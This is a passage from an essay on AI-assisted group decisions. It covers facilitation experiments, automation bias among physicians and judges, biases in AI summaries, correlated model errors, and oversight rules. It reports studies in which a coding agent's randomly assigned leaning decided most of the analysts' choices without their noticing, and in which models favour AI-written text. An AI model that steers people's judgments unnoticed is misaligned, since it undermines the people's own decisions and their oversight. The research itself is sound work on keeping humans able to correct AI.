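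The measurements of minority weight partly answer the objection because they do not depend on what participants believed. But the main evidence that the machine works is approval ratings, which do depend on those beliefs. A group that uses such a system can reduce the risk by explaining the voting rule to members beforehand and showing them how the software predicted they would rank the drafts, so that they can correct any wrong predictions.

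Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI to help people deliberate by summarising arguments, translating, and identifying points of agreement, but want to keep it separate from formal decisions and leave the judgment to citizens. By that standard, a council could debate the AI's statement as a draft, but should not adopt it merely because the AI predicts that most members would approve.

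### When each member holds part of the evidence

A committee also has to pool what its members know. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile tasks*, in which each member has some facts that the others lack. Each member's facts make the best option look worse than it is, so the group can identify it only by combining everyone's facts.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each favourable fact counts as plus one and each unfavourable fact as minus one, the cities score as follows.

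| City | All the facts | Any one member's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Eldoron | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Myloria | 2 | 3 |
| Cragnio | 0 | 1 or 2 |

Eldoron was clearly the best city, but all five members of each group started with reason to prefer Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message urging them to share information, and some had a sixth participant as facilitator. In the rest, GPT-4o was the facilitator, asking quiet members for their facts and keeping track of pros and cons. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities.

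Groups helped by GPT-4o shared more information than groups without help but made no better choices. They mentioned about three more of the 30 facts, and every member contributed something new in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of the groups without help.

| Help | Chose Eldoron | Would have chosen it by counting the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 21% | 48% |
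| Human facilitator | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 63% |

The differences between the rows could all be due to chance, but the gap between the columns suggests that sharing more facts could fix only part of the problem. Groups without help mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron about twice as often as they chose it. Their choices followed the evidence about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, almost twice as strongly as the evidence about Eldoron.

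A simple tally of the available facts would therefore have far outperformed the discussion, much as Meehl's formulas outperformed clinicians who had the same information. But the tally succeeds partly by definition, because the researchers used the same scoring to decide which city was best. A real committee might reasonably think that good transport matters more than friendly residents, so it would have to agree on the weights before it could defer to the total.

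#### Why a later experiment found a benefit

In Córdova and colleagues' test on hiring decisions, a GPT-5 facilitator raised the share of groups that chose correctly from 32.6% to 56.5%. In the city task, the share choosing correctly was eight percentage points lower with GPT-4o than without help. Chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two effects less than 1% of the time, but the experiments differed in many ways.

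| | City task | Hiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Members' first impressions | All favour the same wrong city | Each favours a different candidate |
| How to judge the options | Members decide | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
| When the AI speaks | Every 90 seconds, and when asked | When it rates a message as useful enough |
| Argues against early agreement | No | Yes |
| What counts as a correct decision | A majority chooses the best option | All members choose the best option |

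The first impressions are probably the most important difference. In each hiring group, the three members leaned towards different candidates out of three, so someone always began with a reason to support the right one. The facilitator only had to help that person get a hearing. In the city task, no one initially favoured Eldoron, and five people had to give up a view they all shared. Córdova and colleagues note that aligning members' first preferences would make their task harder.

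The hiring groups also knew exactly how to compare the candidates. Once the ratings were in the chat, anyone could add them up and settle the argument. But a member of a city group could hear every fact and still think Myloria was the better choice.

The scoring also matters, because only the hiring task required unanimity. In the city task, a majority was enough for a correct decision, so a facilitator could gain nothing by persuading a last dissenter, and 254 of the 281 groups were unanimous anyway. Members of the hiring groups also earned a bonus only if they all chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups sent about 60% more messages agreeing on a choice.

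Half of the facilitated hiring groups had a shared facilitator, and in the other half each member received private messages. Both versions led to 26 correct decisions in 46 groups. With private messages, members revealed only slightly more hidden facts about the best candidate than without help (1.9 against 1.7), so fact-sharing cannot explain much of the benefit. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the messages helped members act on facts they had already heard. The score could also have improved because the messages made agreement easier.

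The facilitators' style may also have contributed. GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words and kept arriving throughout a ten-minute chat, and some participants found them disruptive or felt rushed. GPT-5 scored each of its three kinds of message after every new comment, and sent one only if it scored above 70 out of 100 and nobody had written in the meantime. These two experiments cannot separate the effects of this timing, the counterarguments and the stronger model. Alsobay and colleagues have released their software, so other researchers could run the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task to investigate this.

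For now, a hiring committee or medical panel has better evidence for pooling its facts before anyone forms a preference. Alsobay and colleagues cite a review of 24 studies in which groups were far more likely to choose correctly when every member had all the information from the start. Each member could write down what they know, and an AI could compile the notes into one list showing who supplied each item. Neither experiment tested this approach, but the facilitator would not have to change minds already made up.

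### Sorting responses to a public consultation

Most people who advise a government do so by sending in comments when it consults the public, without deliberating with anyone. Officials read the comments and sort them into themes. In Britain, the government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do the sorting. According to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), the AI generates a set of themes for each question and then matches the responses to them.

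The Consult AI tool had its first live test in a Scottish Government consultation on regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool* reports that the tool handled over 2,000 responses to six open questions. Scottish officials checked and refined the AI's themes. They also reviewed the responses by hand and in most cases agreed with the themes the AI had assigned them.

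Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* reports an *F1 score* of 0.76 for the tool. This measure combines the share of the AI's labels that the experts also chose with the share of the experts' labels that the AI found. If the AI and the experts each assigned 100 theme labels to a batch of responses and 76 matched, the score would be 0.76. The AI would have added 24 labels that the experts rejected and missed 24 that they chose. The BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* quotes officials calling the results "nearly identical" to those of humans, which is hard to reconcile with that many mismatches.

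Officials were probably thinking of the overall ranking of themes, which the mismatches hardly affected. A ranking can stay the same even when the AI makes many mistakes. If 900 people mention safety and 300 mention cost, an AI that misses a quarter of each will count 675 and 225, in the same order. But if five nurses point out a loophole in the proposed law and the AI misses all five comments, the ranking would not change, and the law could still be worse as a result. Such comments are especially likely to be missed because, as Enríquez and colleagues note, AI summaries often under-represent minority views.

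The ranking of themes by frequency also gets more attention than it deserves. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the most common theme among respondents may not be the most common opinion among the public. Officials also read consultations partly to find arguments and facts they had overlooked, and a single good response can provide one.

#### How much checking to keep

In the trial, officials looked at every response. The government planned to stop doing this on major consultations, according to *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press release from DSIT, the UK's technology department. Officials would still review the themes and could search the sorted responses on a dashboard, but the AI's label would become the default.

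The case for that change depends on the size of the consultation. The median time to review a response in the trial was 23 seconds. If 2,000 people each answered six questions, one official working at that speed would need about 77 hours, or two working weeks, to check all 12,000 answers. With 100,000 respondents, it would take more than two years. A department can therefore check every answer in a small consultation, and needs to rely on the AI's sorting only in a large one.

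*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Incubator's own account, says that the government spends an estimated £20 million a year analysing about 500 consultations, and that early tests suggested the tool would be 400 times cheaper. That would cut the average cost from £40,000 to £100, and the savings could pay for a good deal of human checking.

Some of that checking should use a blind random sample, with two officials independently labelling the same few hundred answers. The department would then know how often the AI disagrees with an official and how often two officials disagree with each other. If the two rates are similar, many of the AI's mismatches are probably cases where careful readers would disagree anyway.

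## Keeping people able to overrule the aggregate

Groups that adopt an AI's judgment usually keep the right to overrule it. That right is useful only if members notice when the AI is wrong and seldom overrule it when it is right. Both are difficult, even for people with training and experience.

### Physicians who missed planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues on whether training protects doctors against bad AI advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice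 on three of the cases.

Physicians who got sound advice on all six cases scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores are averages over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

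Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. The trial cannot rule that out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group working without advice. The comparison group received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from the benefit of that advice rather than harm from the errors.

The reply weakens the claim that doctors place special trust in machines, but it does not make doctors a better safeguard. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes needs to know how many they catch, whatever their reason for missing the rest. An AI can also repeat the same mistake in every similar case, while a misinformed colleague usually misleads only a few people.

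Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this study, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

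Such a light can help only when the other models spot the error. These errors were planted, so a second model had a good chance of disagreeing with them. Language models often make the same unplanted mistakes as one another, and the light might then stay green. A hospital could check for this by running the rating on past cases where its AI made unplanted mistakes. It should also count false alarms, since a red light on correct advice may lead a doctor to reject it.

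### Groups follow AI advice more than individuals do

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups catch mistakes that a single person misses. In the study, 326 online workers read a real defendant's profile, saw a prediction from COMPAS (a commercial risk tool that American courts have used), and judged whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Some decided alone, while others discussed each case in a chatroom, in groups of two or three, until they agreed.

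| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 58% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups scored 13 points higher than individuals when COMPAS was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, so their extra reliance improves accuracy only if the tool is right more than about 54% of the time. It was right on 57% of the profiles in this experiment. If groups treated an AI that is right 85% of the time in the same way, they would outscore individuals by about nine points but still follow it in two thirds of the cases it got wrong.

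Judging from the chat logs, one reason may be that groups had to agree before moving on, and some that could not agree used the AI to break the tie. "Let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. The AI's prediction also appeared at the top of every chat, and some discussions began with a member endorsing it. A panel can avoid using the AI as a tiebreaker by taking a vote or by sending the dispute to another person, as in the hybrid confirmation tree.

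Relying on the AI less did not by itself make groups more accurate. Chiang and colleagues measured beforehand how much each participant's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed more in these respects followed the AI less often, but their decisions were no better.

#### An AI that argues against the advice

Committees sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate, arguing against the prevailing view. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 in this role with 120 groups. Members first made their own predictions, then saw those of a risk tool, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of the tool's training data. In the experiment, the tool was right about only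 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others.

The devil's advocate had four versions. It argued against either the tool's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either asked three questions at the start or joined in throughout. Only the version that argued against the tool throughout significantly raised accuracy, by at most about seven percentage points. The evidence for that gain is weak (p = 0.047), because testing four versions would produce at least one such result by chance nearly one time in five. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed the tool's wrong predictions.

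This makes sense because a program that objects to every prediction doesn't help people tell which ones to doubt, and this one had no information about the gap in the tool's training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest supplying that information in future. A group that knows its AI has rarely seen a certain kind of case could also tell its members so whenever such a case comes up.

Constant objections also have social drawbacks. Members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest ratings, and they found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of groups with no devil's advocate did. Some people ignored the program when it repeated itself.

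#### Agreement among several AIs

A group may instead consult several AIs and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba studied how this affects individuals in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). They recruited 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site to predict people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations for its predictions.

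Advice from three AIs improved people's accuracy more than advice from one on incomes (74% against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not significantly more on reoffending. Five AIs brought no further gain. How people used the advice of three AIs depended heavily on whether all three agreed.

| | Incomes | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when all three AIs disagreed with it | 21% | 42% | 32% |
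| Kept a right answer when two of the three disagreed with it | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Switched to the right answer when all three AIs gave it | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the right answer when two of the three gave it | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people more likely to keep their own answers, which preserved many right answers but also left more wrong ones uncorrected. People who had disagreed with the panel's majority were right in the end slightly more often when the panel was unanimous than when it was divided. When five AIs split three to two, participants were no more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

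Following a unanimous panel makes sense if unanimous panels are nearly always right. But these AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Members should know how often unanimous advice has been wrong on their kind of question before they see that five AIs agree.

### Most judges did worse when they overrode

Even people who resist the AI's advice may not improve on it. The best evidence comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but often override the recommendation. By law, judges there must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again.

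A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one just by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants, and the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from cases where other judges chose release.

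On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The result held for violent crimes alone, for missed court dates alone, and separately for defendants of different races and ages.

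The good and bad judges had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, though the good ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These facts bear on whether someone will return to court, and the better judges more often set conditions that addressed them, such as treatment or counselling. The other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, they gave too much weight to things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on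 release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants, and misconduct did not fall.

The survey covers what judges said they considered, so it is weaker evidence than the court records. The judges' advantage may also be smaller against a newer AI. The data in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* start in October 2016, well before courts could have used a language model to find a defendant's treatment history in the case notes.

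### Screeners who caught faulty scores

A study of child protection seems to show the opposite. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has a hotline that receives 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and screeners decide which ones to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the tool they use, which estimates from administrative records how likely an investigation is to end with the child's removal from home. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score it displayed misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

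The screeners had taken the calls, so they had information that was missing from the administrative records the tool relied on. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes how call workers drew on their experience and outside information to pursue cases despite a low score. When a score conflicts with what a caller has just described, the screener has a specific reason to suspect a fault.

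The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people override more often when the score is wrong. Angelova and colleagues asked whether overrides improve results overall, which is harder to achieve when the algorithm is usually right.

Suppose an AI answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Group members override 30 of its 100 wrong answers and 45 of its 900 right ones. They are six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one (30% against 5%), which shows skill at spotting errors. But they lose 45 right answers and gain only 30, so the group's score falls to 885.

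A group cannot solve this just by making overrides unpleasant. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out that people may treat a recommendation as the default and hesitate to depart from it, for instance when a doctor fears the consequences of ignoring standard procedure. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, probably because a judge who follows the algorithm takes less blame if the defendant reoffends. If group members expect blame only for overrides, some will follow advice they have good reason to reject.

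### Losing the skill to disagree

Members who defer for long enough may also become worse at the task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres, which had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

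Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. After the AI was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used it, so they were not keeping the easier patients for unaided examinations. But other changes between the two periods, such as a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas, could also explain the difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have searched less attentively because they were used to the AI's prompts, in which case their performance might recover quickly without it.

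Finding growths during a colonoscopy depends on watching a screen closely, and other kinds of judgment may not decline in the same way. Still, Everett and colleagues name deskilling as a risk for physicians who diagnose with a language model. A group that relies on its members to catch an AI's errors should measure their unaided accuracy regularly, so that it doesn't first discover a decline during an outage or after a faulty update, when it needs their skill.

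### Rules for overriding

Members should write down their answers, and how sure they are, before they see the aggregate. The chair can then see how many members disagreed with the aggregate before seeing it. If most did, the panel should discuss the case before adopting the aggregate. Recording answers first will not stop members from abandoning right ones. In the experiments on devil's advocates and several AIs, all participants answered first, and many still followed wrong advice.

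A member who wants to overrule the aggregate should name a specific fact that the AI could not have known, and explain how they learned it and why it changes the answer. The group should also accept evidence that the AI's input or output is faulty, the kind of problem the screeners seem to have caught.

| Reason for the override | Should it count? |
|---|---|
| The patient said this morning that she had stopped taking her tablets, and her notes do not mention it | Yes |
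| The score draws on another child's records | Yes |
| The AI gave too little weight to the defendant's age | No, because the AI already had his age |
| A similar case went badly last month | No, unless something connects the two cases |

When the AI is a language model, a member who wants to overrule it can often test their reason by adding the new fact to the case and running it again. If the recommendation changes, the group may not need to overrule it. The member should enter the fact but not their preferred answer, because the AI that Everett and colleagues tested often repeated physicians' diagnoses when it had seen them.

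This rule will block some good overrides, because people sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what. The rule is still worth having if it blocks many more bad ones. In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose it cuts overrides of wrong answers from 30 to 20 and overrides of right answers from 45 to 10. The group would then answer 910 correctly, compared with 900 if it never overrode the AI and 885 under the old practice.

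**Groups should limit and review overrides.** Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who overrode a test's recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. A group can require a second person to approve each override, as Allegheny County did in some cases, and investigate when the override rate passes a set threshold. The threshold should not be an absolute cap, because good members will override the software much more often if it breaks, and a cap would force them to accept its errors. A sudden rise in overrides should lead the group to check the AI as well as the people.

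Reviewers should look at accepted recommendations too, or members will learn that following the AI is always safe. Blind audit samples can supply these cases. Over time the group can give more freedom to members whose overrides have been good, but it needs a fair number of cases to identify them. On yes-or-no questions, a member who only guessed would have a 2% chance of being right in at least 15 of 20 overrides. Among 50 such members, one on average would do that well by luck, so the group should confirm a good record on new cases before it relaxes the rules for anyone.

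**Unaided practice.** The Polish doctors were still doing many colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell, which suggests that some unaided work is not always enough to prevent a decline. Practice should therefore include feedback, in which members judge a case alone and then learn the right answer and what they missed. The group can use its audit cases for this once the answers are known.

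Members also need practice in catching the AI's mistakes, which are rare if the AI is good. The group can use the method of Qazi and colleagues and plant errors in the advice on old cases, where no patient or defendant can be harmed. It should include plenty of correct advice, because members who expect an error in every case will learn to reject everything. The group can then tell each member what share of the planted errors they caught and what share of the correct advice they rejected.

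## Errors an AI aggregator introduces

A formula that averages forecasts or counts votes applies the same rule to every input, but a language model that combines written opinions has to judge what each person meant and which points deserve space. It can get both wrong even if nobody is trying to steer the result. Members may not notice these errors, because they usually read the combined text without checking the original contributions.

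### Which opinions a summary loses

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models as summarisers of public opinion. They collected 300 opinions from Americans on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, refugees and tariffs. Five of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, turned samples of these opinions into 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, then gave one summary marks out of five for how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it.

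The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would score a given summary, and then used it to compare all 18 models. To see how minorities fared, they gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than other participants. On DeliberationJudge's scale of 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. A gap of 0.08 equals about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale that people used.

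The researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. The gap for these opinions averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random. It varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040, although they ranged from a tiny open model to GPT-5, so newer models may well have the same weakness.

Some of this gap may come from the way the researchers measured it. Software that selects opinions unlike the rest will select ones that a summary of the rest doesn't match, and DeliberationJudge may score unusual opinions low because its training data included few of them. A short summary also can't give a view held by three people as much space as one held by 200, but officials still need to know that the view exists and why people hold it. The problem may be worse in large consultations, since the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities in small groups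 proportional weight.

Summary quality rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. A council with several hundred responses could summarise them in batches and compare the result with a single summary of all the responses.

### Why another AI is a poor judge of the summary

A second AI may not judge the fairness of a summary as people would. Zhu and colleagues gave general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries that the human raters had seen. The models' ratings never correlated with the human ratings above 0.4 on any criterion, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

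DeliberationJudge did better, with an overall correlation of about 0.48, against about 0.20 for the next best model. But its training and test ratings came from the same ten questions, so it may do worse on a council's own topics. Some disagreement is also unavoidable, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently.

### Checking the summary against the contributions

The people who disagreed with the majority are the best judges of whether the summary includes their view. A committee can show them the draft. In a large consultation, officials can ask about 50 people from each side to rate how well it reflects their perspective, as Zhu and colleagues did. If ratings vary by about a point from person to person, a sample of that size will usually detect a gap as large as the one on tariffs. Officials should also ask what is missing, because some dissenters will give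 a low rating to an accurate summary of a discussion they lost.

Another check is to plant a known minority view. Suppose a council has 300 comments on a new bus timetable. An official makes a copy of the data and adds five comments from imaginary night-shift workers who object that the first bus leaves after their shift begins. If only four of ten summaries include the objection, the council should expect the aggregator to omit real objections of that size more often than not. Even if all ten include it, the failure rate could still be one in four, so a cautious council would run the test about 30 times. It can also vary the number of planted comments to find out how many people have to raise a point before the aggregator reports it. A person should write the planted comments, because models tend to favour AI-written text.

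To detect invented or exaggerated claims, the council can number the contributions and have the aggregator list the ones that support each claim. An official can then look up a few for each claim and find, for example, that a view attributed to "many residents" came from two people. Checking three contributions for each of 20 claims would take 23 minutes, at the 23 seconds per response that Scottish officials needed in the Consult trial.

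To find what the summary left out, the official has to draw contributions at random and check whether each one's main point appears in the summary. Tracing the summary's claims back to their sources cannot reveal these omissions.

### When the order of the inputs matters

Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among the models' weaknesses, but their test found no consistent effect. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and DeliberationJudge scored how well each summary represented each comment. The scores rose and fell along the list without a clear trend. The test could have missed cases where reordering the comments changes the summary but no position does better on average.

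Order matters much more when a model has to choose between two texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed experiments in which older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between two descriptions of the same product, paper or film. The models saw each pair in both orders. In the median run, order alone decided 40% of the pairs, with the model choosing the same position both times. Llama 3.1 chose the first text 92% of the time in one run, while GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another.

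Suppose a committee asks an aggregator to compare two equally good proposals, and 40% of its verdicts favour whichever is listed first, regardless of merit. The first proposal wins all of those and half of the others, or 70% in total.

A group can test whether input order affects the result by shuffling the inputs and running the aggregator again. A language model may give different answers to identical inputs, so the group should also repeat the original order several times. If the result varies more between orders than between repeats, order is affecting it. When there are only two options, the group can run both orders every time, accept the verdicts that stay the same, and decide the rest itself. It should keep doing this even if the model once passed the test, since in two runs of the same task on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

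### Why ten models may be little better than two

Consulting several models protects against one model's mistakes only if the models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

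Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and designs differed. If a group replaces its models with more accurate ones, the new models may therefore correct each other less.

Some questions mislead almost every model into the same wrong answer. Suppose all models choose the same wrong answer on 15 of 100 questions, and each model gets 80 of the other 85 right, with unrelated errors. A single model scores 80. A majority vote of three models scores 84, and a vote of eleven scores 85, which adding more models cannot improve. If all the errors had been unrelated, the vote of eleven would have scored 99.

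*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of that shortfall. A group that knows from past cases which model is best should use that model instead of the vote.

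A formula from forecasting shows how much adding models improves the accuracy of an average of numerical ratings. If any two models' errors have correlation r, the average of n models is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Two models are worth | Ten models are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | No limit |
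| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last row uses a correlation measured by Kim and colleagues. The researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with ratings they had made themselves. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because when a human rating was wrong, all the models would have appeared to share an error.

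Shared judgments also limit the value of a second opinion. In a simulation with real résumés, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers' choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but someone who appeals to a second panel may not get an independent judgment even if that panel uses a different company's model.

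Agreement among models is occasionally a sign that the humans are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 test questions that all 37 models had apparently answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven the answer key was mistaken or the question had more than one right answer. Such cases were rare, and the answer key was usually right, but when every model contradicts a group, members should recheck their answer before dismissing the models'.

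#### Swapping the model

A group can check for errors peculiar to one model by running the same contributions through another. If the two summaries differ on who supports what, someone has to reread the original contributions. If they agree, the group has learned less, since both models may have made the same mistake.

Brand names are a poor guide to which models differ. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between the models. A group that has past cases to test models on should choose a second model that is often right when its first model is wrong.

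A group choosing a replacement for its current AI model should not let that model grade the candidates, because the group could then reject a better one. Kim and colleagues explain that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, and marks a right answer as wrong if it missed that question itself. The judge therefore overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones.

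### Members who ask the same model first

Human judgments can lose their independence in the same way. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. They evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The task involved five decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. A random draw determined which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts.

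The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, its option, drawn at even odds, would have matched their choices about half the time, so the agent probably determined around 72% of the decisions. Yet about half of the analysts surveyed later rated the final recommendation as more their own ideas than the AI's. Asking members whether the AI influenced them is therefore a weak way to detect its influence.

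Suppose that five members of a panel each consult an agent with the same leaning, and each follows it 86% of the time. At least four will choose the option it favours in 85% of cases, and a majority will in 98%. The chair would see five experts in strong agreement, but they would have agreed just as strongly on the other option if the agent had favoured it. Voting normally cancels out individual quirks, but here it increases the effect of the agent's leaning.

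The trial measured influence rather than error, because both options were reasonable. The agent also did much of the analysis, so members who only ask a chatbot a question may follow it less often. Even so, members should record their own views before consulting a model and note which model they used.

The panel can also test for the problem by having randomly chosen members work on some past cases without AI. If members who use the model agree with each other far more often than those who don't, but are no more accurate, their extra agreement is not evidence that they are right.

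### A preference for AI-written text

An aggregator often has to weigh a person's contribution against an AI's, and how each is written can affect the result. Laurito and colleagues first reported this in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), whose experiments Żatuchin re-analysed. Each product, paper and film had one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and an AI one. On average, they chose the AI description about 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

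The models' preference for AI-written text may sometimes reflect quality. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that people do not always prefer human writing, particularly when they cannot tell where a text came from. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers often preferred AI-written stories until they learned who had written them. But quality does not easily explain the results for product descriptions, where every model chose GPT-4's versions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people, who did not know the source, chose them only 36% of the time.

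Żatuchin also asked whether models prefer their own text to that of other models. In the product test, they chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three tests, the difference was about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The experiments would almost certainly have detected a difference of ten points and probably one of five.

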